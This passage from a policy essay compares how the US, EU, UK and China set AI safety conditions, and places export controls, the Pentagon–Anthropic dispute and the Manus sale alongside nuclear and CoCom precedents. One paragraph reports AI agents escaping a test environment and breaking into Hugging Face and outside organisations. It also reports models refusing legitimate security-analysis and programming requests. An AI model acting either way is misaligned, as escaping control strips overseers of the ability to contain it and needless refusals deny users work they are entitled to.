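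Lutnick kept the power to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal. This is a fair criticism, because a developer that doesn't know what would trigger another ban can't tell which safety work would prevent one, and may put its effort into pleasing officials instead.

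The government therefore obtained a real safety condition. It never asked for one in its Gulf chip deals, though it had at least as much leverage there. The difference may be that officials now faced a specific danger and could act on it without giving up any revenue or investment.

### From one company to a wider practice

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up voluntary pre-release reviews of models. The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials had until August to design a classified test to decide which models the reviews should cover. The executive order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing or approval of AI models.

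OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, it offered the model first to a small group of partners and called this a short-term step. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government, but Wingrove and Metz write that the government approved the partners, which would be a much stronger role.

Staged access became more common from July. Constantin reported that the White House was dictating who could use new models, but the White House denies that it approves releases.

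The denial is formally correct, because no general law or order required developers to get approval. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a request in July had just seen Anthropic's best models become unavailable for 18 days, and might reasonably treat the request as an instruction. The government thus gets the benefit of a licensing system without having to publish standards or defend its decisions in court.

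Informal reviews have some merit, because writing a detailed rule can take longer than developing a new model, and officials can adapt a request to the danger they find. OpenAI objected that the reviews were not sustainable, but both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models. By September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had Mythos 5.1.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, five Democratic senators asked the administration to say which agencies decide, what standards they use, and how a company can challenge a decision. The senators supported government action against dangerous models but wanted Congress to set the terms by law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September two senators proposed an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department that could fine companies up to $250,000 a day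 for each violation.

At the start of December, the June controls had not been reimposed and the public could use Fable 5. Anthropic still chose the customers for its Mythos models, in consultation with the US government. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it said it was coordinating with the government on restoring access for its foreign partners, though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

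### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that the US government has had to improvise. The Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, including those from American companies. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" has obligations that are mostly safety conditions: it must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that frontier models generally exceed.

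The obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

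Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales, so for a large developer, losing European customers indefinitely is a stronger threat than a fine.

The Commission has begun with its mildest power, the formal request for information. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests, covering safety, security and copyright.

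The EU AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

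Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, presumably in part because it regulates models on the EU market and the OpenAI agent was in an internal test. If the Commission can't act on what happens in a developer's internal tests, it has to wait until a dangerous model goes on sale.

In September Regnier said that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these rules. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, which has to ask questions before it imposes penalties. But its evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan 2026). In late November campaigners were still urging European leaders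 to back full enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The EU eventually got access to Mythos. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

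ENISA's access doesn't show that the EU can make a developer open a model to its regulator. The timing suggests that the Commission's new powers helped, since access came less than six weeks after they took effect, and Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use them to get Mythos if needed. But he credited "constructive engagement" rather than a legal demand, and Anthropic may have been waiting until Washington was comfortable with more foreign users. Also, the regulator that enforces the Act is the AI Office, while ENISA's job is to protect networks.

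### What each government obtained

| Government | Required change to a model | Testing before release | Use of a restricted model | Main source of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | New classifier on Fable 5 | Yes, with more promised | Yes, from April | Export-control orders |
| United Kingdom | None announced | Yes for Fable 5, reportedly not for Mythos 5.1 | Direct testing of Mythos Preview by May | Technical skill and the developers' goodwill |
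| European Union | None announced | None announced | OpenAI's models, then Mythos 5 by September | A large market and, from August, the AI Act |
| Japan and India | None announced | None announced | Mythos Preview for some organisations, according to press reports | Widely used software and infrastructure worth protecting |

This fits the prediction that a home state can impose more burdensome conditions than a foreign market can. The United States got a change to a model in 18 days, while the EU got ordinary use of Mythos about four months after OpenAI's first offer. No other government could have overcome US opposition by offering better terms, because the United States could forbid the sale.

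Still, the American result rests on one order against one company that was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so it is hard to know whether officials would have treated a friendlier developer as harshly. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 without a public order, perhaps because it was more cooperative or because it had learned from Anthropic's experience. The comparison may also understate British influence, because a developer can fix a weakness that the institute finds without announcing who found it.

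Governments also had different aims. The United States wanted to keep a dangerous capability from foreign spies, Britain wanted to measure it, and most others wanted to use it to defend their own computers. Conditions meant to keep the capability from spies could make it harder for other countries to defend themselves. According to Axios, the June shutdown weakened the cyber defences of American allies that had relied on the models.

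### Looking for another supplier

The shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to want alternatives. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on one option. European companies worried that Washington could switch off their AI without notice, and some people called for models built in Europe, according to a Bloomberg column summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI customers still fear a U.S. kill switch* (2026).

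The EU has a "tech sovereignty" plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. The Commission has had a vice-president for this goal since 2024, and the June order made the case for it easier to explain. The plan will not help with frontier models soon, because Europe has no developer at that level and much less computing capacity than the United States. For the next few years, a European government that lost access to the best American models would have to use a weaker one.

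Chinese developers offer the most readily available substitute. Many publish the weights of their models, and no government can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded. The five senators warned that unpredictable American restrictions would push customers towards these models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. The rise reflects investors' expectations, perhaps shaped by more than the order, and isn't evidence that customers switched.

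The senators had a better example in the Hugging Face break-in. The company used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused too many of its requests. A program for analysing an attack can look a lot like a program for carrying one out, so safeguards against attacks often block the analysis too. The new classifier on Fable 5 blocks more harmless programming requests, so some of Anthropic's customers may also go elsewhere.

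Users who switch to a downloaded model also escape Fable 5's safety conditions. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Fable 5 and update its classifiers, but the developer of a downloaded model can't see how people use it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. An American order that pushes a foreign bank from Fable 5 to a downloaded model could leave the bank with fewer protections.

How much pressure this puts on Washington depends on the task. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report, so it was an adequate substitute for that work. Mythos had no public equivalent for the hardest cybersecurity work. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, the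 United States will be able to make other countries accept its terms for Mythos-level abilities only until sometime between December 2026 and June 2027, unless its developers stay ahead with better models.

Beijing can also limit this alternative, and Li found that the government has been tightening control over China's frontier models. A foreign ministry that relies on Chinese models to avoid an American ban can keep using the weights it has already downloaded, but it will need Beijing's permission for upgrades.

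## Can a developer escape one government's terms by turning to another?

A developer that dislikes its home state's terms has to look for another government, much as foreign customers who feared another American shutdown looked for other suppliers. Anthropic had a reason to do so in the spring of 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over limits that the company wanted on the use of its model and the government didn't. The case therefore also shows what happens to a developer's own safety conditions when the buyer can turn to another developer.

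### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025. That policy changed in January 2026, when a strategy memorandum told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts within 180 days, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The memorandum stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably do what people intend. Rosen sees the memorandum as part of a push to outpace China. If so, fear of falling behind weakened a safety condition before any developer had threatened to leave, as the race models predict.

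Anthropic refused to accept the clause without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used for firms, such as Huawei, that were linked to adversaries. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March.

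As Rosen points out, the Pentagon could have ended the contract or asked for new bids. Hegseth instead ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls such a ban a "death sentence" for a company that depends on Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also blocked the order to contractors and President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's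 argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

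The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

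### Britain's offer

British officials saw the quarrel as an opportunity. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* summarises a *Financial Times* report that staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had drafted proposals for Anthropic, including a larger London office and a dual share listing in London and the United States. The prime minister's office supported the work. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to recommend the city as a stable base.

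Officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May. In September, Anthropic was still headquartered in San Francisco and was fighting the designation in American courts.

Even if Anthropic's London office grew, it would be hard to attribute the growth to the British government's offer. The company already had about 200 employees in Britain. OpenAI, which had no such dispute with Washington, also committed in February to expanding in London, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*.

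There is also no sign that Britain's interest improved Anthropic's position with Washington. The Pentagon kept defending the designation, and in June the Commerce Department issued its order against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The relief Anthropic got came from Judge Lin. The outside option principle would predict this, because Anthropic could have accepted everything Britain offered and still been subject to the same American orders. A second listing gives a company more investors but does not change which state's law governs it. Anthropic could also seek investors without London's help, and City AM reported that it was already in early talks with leading Wall Street banks about selling shares to the public.

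To escape American terms, Anthropic would have had to move its legal home, its model weights and most of its researchers, and find enough computing power abroad to train its next model. The US government could have used export controls to stop the weights from leaving. A foreign buyer would probably have faced review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block acquisitions on security grounds. Even in London, the company would have needed Nvidia chips and Amazon servers, and both suppliers must obey American orders wherever their customers are. In the earlier formula, the cost of moving was very high, and the US government could reduce the value of whatever Anthropic moved to.

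Britain does not seem to have asked for much in return, since the reported proposals contain no safety condition. The obvious condition would have been a guarantee that its AI Security Institute could test new models, because the institute's access still depended on developers' goodwill. A government trying to attract a developer may be reluctant to make demands of it, even ones that are easy to meet.

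### The Pentagon turns to OpenAI

The Pentagon had a much better alternative than Anthropic did. It was completing an agreement with OpenAI as it blacklisted Anthropic. Neither company's contract is public, so a comparison has to rely on their statements and on press reports:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" clause | Refused | Accepted |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Restricted |
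| Fully autonomous weapons | Prohibited | The model may not direct them |
| Mass surveillance of foreigners | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Means of enforcement | Usage policy and restrictions built into Claude | Use only through the cloud, with OpenAI's cleared engineers working at the Pentagon |

The two sets of limits look alike, but OpenAI's may be weaker, depending on how they fit with the clause it accepted. If they only forbid what is already illegal, they will loosen whenever the law does. Existing law leaves gaps on both subjects. For example, the Pentagon's rule that autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous testing is an internal directive from 2023, which the department can rewrite without Congress's approval. A flat ban in a contract would still bind the Pentagon after such a change.

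However, OpenAI may be better able to enforce its terms, because a model that runs only in the cloud stays under the company's control. This helps only if its engineers see enough of the classified work to notice a breach and the contract lets OpenAI stop it.

The Pentagon therefore used a second supplier to get a clause that the first had refused. It isn't clear whether it also got weaker limits in practice. If OpenAI's restrictions are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon gained little military freedom by switching, and the quarrel must have been partly about something else. Judge Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. The appeals court's majority instead accepted that the Pentagon was worried about reliability.

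But OpenAI faced a public backlash over the deal, and within days Sam Altman was trying to amend it, conceding that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Chatham House. Claude's downloads rose. A developer that sells to both the public and the armed forces can lose customers if it appears to have no limits, so it has some reason to keep its limits even when a military buyer would prefer otherwise.

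Hegseth allowed six months for the Pentagon to change suppliers, and the military was reportedly relying heavily on Claude in its war with Iran. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude with no limits is worth $200 million to the Pentagon, a competitor's model is worth $180 million at the same price, and switching costs $30 million. Anthropic can then insist on limits that cost the Pentagon up to $50 million. A developer is therefore best able to keep its conditions when its model is clearly the best or the customer has built its systems around it. In the actual dispute, neither advantage was large enough, or the Pentagon cared more about establishing that suppliers don't set terms.

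The designation probably puts more pressure on other developers than competition from OpenAI does. A company that could lose only a $200 million contract will keep its limits if it values them at more than that. If refusing would also cost it $2 billion in other business, it will keep them only if it values them at more than $2.2 billion. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The concern is reasonable because such a threat works even if no developer is willing to undercut the others' limits.

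### What OpenAI asks of host states

A developer can also try to choose among governments when deciding where to build. OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's programme for building data centres with foreign governments so that its models can run on local computers. Under the conditions described in *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, partner countries commit to investing in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States, and OpenAI works with the American officials who run export controls. One of OpenAI's stated principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

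This is almost the reverse of the countries plan of 2017. OpenAI still asks several governments for money, but it now offers them a place in an American coalition instead of an advantage over the United States. The investment terms resemble those of Washington's deal with the UAE. OpenAI has largely adopted American terms, so a host that turns to the company as an alternative to them will still face most of them.

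The programme's security rules mostly protect the models from theft. Nobody may access OpenAI's models or internal systems without its direct approval, and the company monitors everyone who has access. It also promises hardware-based protection, strong encryption and measures against insider threats. The rule closest to a safety condition is OpenAI's commitment to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it at a site, because some models may be too dangerous for some locations.

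The developer sets all of these conditions for the host. The published rules don't give a host government the right to test a model before it arrives or to refuse an update, although an individual agreement could. A country that wanted such a right would do best to put it in the first contract, because OpenAI could still withhold its newest models after construction.

### Why Stargate UK stalled

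OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. They planned to start with about 8,000 Nvidia chips in north-east England and eventually reach 31,000. Public services, banks and national security agencies could then have used OpenAI's models without sending data to the United States.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made a long-term investment possible. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) takes "regulation" to mean copyright, because Britain had not settled whether developers may train models on protected works without permission. But OpenAI did not mention copyright in its statement, and the site was supposed to run models OpenAI had trained elsewhere. No public evidence connects the pause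 to a safety rule.

Electricity prices are a more convincing explanation. The Next Web reports that British industrial prices are more than four times those in the United States. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. At an illustrative American price of $80 per megawatt-hour, that power would cost about $70 million a year, and at four times that price it would cost about $280 million. A developer facing a difference of $210 million a year is unlikely to choose its location to avoid a few million dollars of safety tests.

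Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) describes the pause as part of OpenAI's wider effort to rein in spending before selling shares to the public. Construction continued at Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi was at risk from war, and Iranian authorities explicitly threatened the site.

Another British project had similar trouble in October, when Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's £2 billion data centre at Loughton, near London. Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, attributes the decision to concerns about power supply and notes that Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that the wait for a grid connection had stretched into the 2030s. Nscale said it was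 still committed to the site.

### Threats and what followed them

Companies often mention regulation when they delay an investment or a product, and governments sometimes relax rules later. Showing that the delay caused the change requires evidence that officials would not have relaxed the rules without it.

The best-known threat by an AI developer to leave a market came in May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. In June the European Parliament voted for obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and the final law included a version of them.

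That June, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as "high risk" by default, and that lawmakers had dropped the idea. But OpenAI made that request months before Altman talked of leaving, so ordinary lobbying more likely explains the change than his threat does. The threat was also hard to believe, since OpenAI would have given up a large market to avoid rules that its competitors would have followed.

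Meta, the owner of Facebook, withheld its next models for handling images as well as text from the EU. It announced the decision in July 2024, saying that European regulation was too unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law, which affected whether it could train models on Europeans' posts. Withholding a product is much easier than moving a company, and Meta could still release the models everywhere else.

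In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make it easier to train AI on personal data and to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Meta could fairly call this a concession, but nobody can separate the effect of its decision from other factors. European companies and some member states had also asked for relief, the American government was pressing for it, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Commission also left the safety duties for the most powerful models in place, and its power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026.

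Britain's response to the Stargate pause provides even less evidence of a concession. According to The National (2026), the government said it was still working with OpenAI to create the right conditions for investment, while the opposition's science spokesman, Ben Spencer, blamed high energy costs and regulatory uncertainty. If ministers later cut electricity prices for data centres, they would be helping OpenAI without weakening a safety condition. Competition over where to build data centres may most often lead to this kind of help, because cheap power and quick grid connections are worth more to a developer than lighter safety rules.

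### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a company that makes an AI agent for tasks such as coding an app or preparing a budget, tried to change jurisdictions. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed an early version of the agent. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and on 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026).

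China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine the sale. In March officials called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. They then told the two men not to leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* described this as advice rather than a formal ban, and the ministry said it knew nothing about the matter. On 27 April the government prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

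Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The Chinese government gave no reasons for its decision, but a legal analysis published by Chambers reconstructs how it could claim authority over the deal. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, and the order referred to the "Manus project" instead of the Singapore company's shares. Officials could therefore treat the work done in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as a single matter. The decision is final, and Chinese law allows no appeal to a court. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an article by a lawyer in Beijing, also concludes that moving to Singapore does not protect a company whose technology, data and staff came from China.

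Meta had already closed the deal, but it complied with China's order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June. In July the Chinese company Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026). In August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of their data from its months under Meta. By October it was returning to the Chinese market with $500 million, according to *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026).

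The bargaining formula assumes that a developer is out of the first government's reach once it has moved. Manus had moved, but China still blocked the best offer Manus had received. A Chinese founder considering a move to Singapore now has to consider that Beijing might block a later sale, which makes moving less valuable and gives Beijing more leverage over those who stay.

China intervened only when Manus was about to come under American control, so a quieter move might have succeeded. Officials wanted to keep a technology in China, and there is no sign that they asked Manus to make its product safer. The founders were also within Beijing's reach when it called them to a meeting. The United States would find it much harder to stop the head of an American developer from leaving the country, but it could still refuse to license the export of the company's model weights and of the chips it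 would need abroad.

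## Can states agree on safety conditions and stop undercutting each other?

China could block the sale of Manus, and the United States could shut down Fable 5, because each was dealing with a company it could punish. Neither has that power over the other, so a government that wants its rivals to stop offering easier terms has to agree on common terms with them and find a way to make the agreement last. Suppliers of nuclear technology, machine tools and weapons have all tried this. The nuclear agreement has lasted longest, though the United States is now loosening its own terms.

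### Nuclear suppliers before and after 1975

A country can't make a bomb with a power reactor alone. It also needs a plant for enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both also have civilian uses. Cautious suppliers therefore refuse to sell either technology, and require reactor buyers to accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

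*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that competition between suppliers loosens these conditions, because a buyer can turn to whichever supplier asks for less. Great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel with common terms. Gheorghe expects them to succeed when one power dominates the world, or when two do and their rivalry is mild. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed fairly freely. Only three did so in the next 40 years, and one of them, South Africa, later gave its weapons up.

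India benefited from the early competition between nuclear suppliers. In 1951 France agreed to help it build a research reactor under French supervision. India let other suppliers know enough about the talks to worry them, and in 1955 Britain provided a better design and gave India more control. That summer the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging another reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. India also refused to put its imported facilities under international safeguards. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test with a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology.

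The test alarmed the suppliers. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union brought the main suppliers together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany resisted, but joined under pressure from both superpowers. The group's guidelines of January 1976 discouraged members from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and required strict inspections if they sold one anyway.

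South Korea was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France at the time, and reactors from Canada. The United States first offered it a share in a multinational reprocessing centre, but South Korean officials saw a chance to play the suppliers off against each other. The United States then pressured the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw if it was compensated, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

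The cartel worked less well on Romania. In 1978, two years after the guidelines, France sold Romania shielded chambers for extracting plutonium, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American company had offered. Romania extracted plutonium in 1985. It gave up its nuclear ambitions after the revolution of 1989, and Gheorghe gives much of the credit to the stronger cartel of the 1990s. But the revolution had also removed Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who wanted the option of a bomb.

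In a reply, *Article Review 136*, Early (2020) finds the decline easier to explain by the growth of non-proliferation rules in general, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear-free zones. Suppliers had also learned from India's test which technologies were dangerous to share. Another explanation, from Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), is the supplier's strategic position. For example, a state is more willing to help a country that threatens its enemy than one it might want to attack.

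These explanations are compatible. Learning about the danger gave suppliers a reason to restrain themselves, and the cartel assured each that the others would do the same. The South Korean negotiations are the best evidence that the cartel had an effect of its own, since France was willing to sell until the United States intervened.

### Two Gulf states, two sets of nuclear terms

American law requires a "123 agreement" before the United States can export major nuclear equipment. The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates became known as the gold standard because the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing. The agreement signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 is much looser.

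| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Given up | Possible after a two-year joint study, up to 20 per cent |
| Reprocessing | Given up | Not given up |
| Inspections | The IAEA's Additional Protocol | Extra inspections only where the two countries cooperate |
| Suppliers | Open to foreign competitors | American companies as "partners of choice" |

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit places that hold no declared nuclear material and investigate signs of secret work. Saudi Arabia could build other facilities outside the American partnership, and only its basic safeguards would apply to them.

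The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that criticises the deal, reports that talks had stalled for years because Saudi Arabia refused both the protocol and a ban on enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both conditions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had co-written a bill to make them compulsory when he was a senator.

The administration defends the agreement partly by pointing to competition. In documents quoted in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, it says competitors had taken advantage of American "inaction and indecision". Atlantic Council's *Experts react* includes the argument that Saudi Arabia was going to buy nuclear technology anyway, so the choice was between American involvement and a Russian or Chinese programme. Saudi Arabia had in fact asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies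 to bid for its first two reactors.

But the controversial concession was on enrichment, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another critic, finds no public evidence that China or Russia had offered it. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, also notes that neither country has shown much interest in giving customers enrichment technology. The UAE also had rival bidders in 2009, and bought its reactors from South Korea. The number of reactor suppliers therefore can't explain why the UAE accepted a ban on enrichment and Saudi Arabia didn't.

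The buyers' aims explain more. The UAE had offered to give up enrichment before it signed, to reassure other countries about its first reactors. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the option, and its crown prince had said in 2018 that it would get a bomb if Iran did. The United States also wanted other things from the deal, mainly work for its nuclear industry. President Trump later insisted that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, although the text doesn't require this. As with chips for the Gulf, Washington used its leverage largely for purposes other than safety.

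The agreement is only a partial concession. Saudi Arabia has no power reactor yet, and the joint study may conclude that enrichment there makes no commercial sense. Menton notes that only two of the 26 American agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the gold standard. Requiring the Additional Protocol was much more common.

Congress can block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal only with a veto-proof majority. According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute on 3 December 2026, the deal will probably take effect later that month.

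Other buyers may now ask for the same. The UAE's agreement lets it seek a revision if a neighbour gets easier terms from the United States, so a concession to one customer can spread to another even when no rival supplier is involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can do little to prevent this. Since 2011 its guidelines have made the Additional Protocol, or a comparable arrangement, a condition for supplying enrichment technology, but they are not binding, and the United States was the member that pushed for them.

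Gheorghe predicted in 2019 that Saudi Arabia would use China's easier terms to make the United States and Russia relax theirs. Washington has relaxed its terms, though apparently China had not offered uranium enrichment. Early's proposed test of her theory is whether transfers of sensitive technology rise sharply over 10 to 20 years. One agreement, under which no such technology has yet been transferred, is not enough to show whether they will.

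### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included both sides of the Cold War, CoCom included only one. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and nearly all of NATO. Members agreed on lists of goods to control, and any member could veto an exception. CoCom had no treaty, so each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

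American aid helped to hold the group together early on, because under a 1951 US law countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose it. That threat weakened as Europe and Japan recovered. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer apply stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union, and other members followed. In 1982 the United States used sanctions to try to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The allies agreed that the Soviet army was a threat, but many didn't think the pipeline was. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

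In the worst known breach, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, delivered four large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard between 1982 and 1984 for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could cut very precise propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to find. Toshiba Machine got its export permission by describing the machines as simpler models.

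This came to light because an employee of the Japanese trading company involved reported it in 1985, not because CoCom discovered it. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The penalties came in 1987 and 1988. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. The US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred the US government from buying from their parent companies. Congress had considered a much wider ban on Toshiba's products, but American companies that used its parts lobbied against it.

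Analysts still disagree about how much the machines helped quiet Soviet submarines, which had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian police found that companies in several other CoCom countries had made similar sales, so Toshiba was less unusual than one would guess from its punishment. But the affair led Japan and Norway to tighten their controls. CoCom could make a breach costly once someone had exposed it, mainly because the offenders needed the American market.

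CoCom closed in 1994, after the threat it was built to counter had gone. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no veto over each other's sales.

### The arms talks of 1977 and 1978

President Jimmy Carter wanted to reduce arms sales to poorer countries, but he knew American restraint would achieve little if other suppliers took over the orders. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore held four rounds of talks between December 1977 and December 1978. France and Britain, also major exporters, waited to see whether the superpowers would agree.

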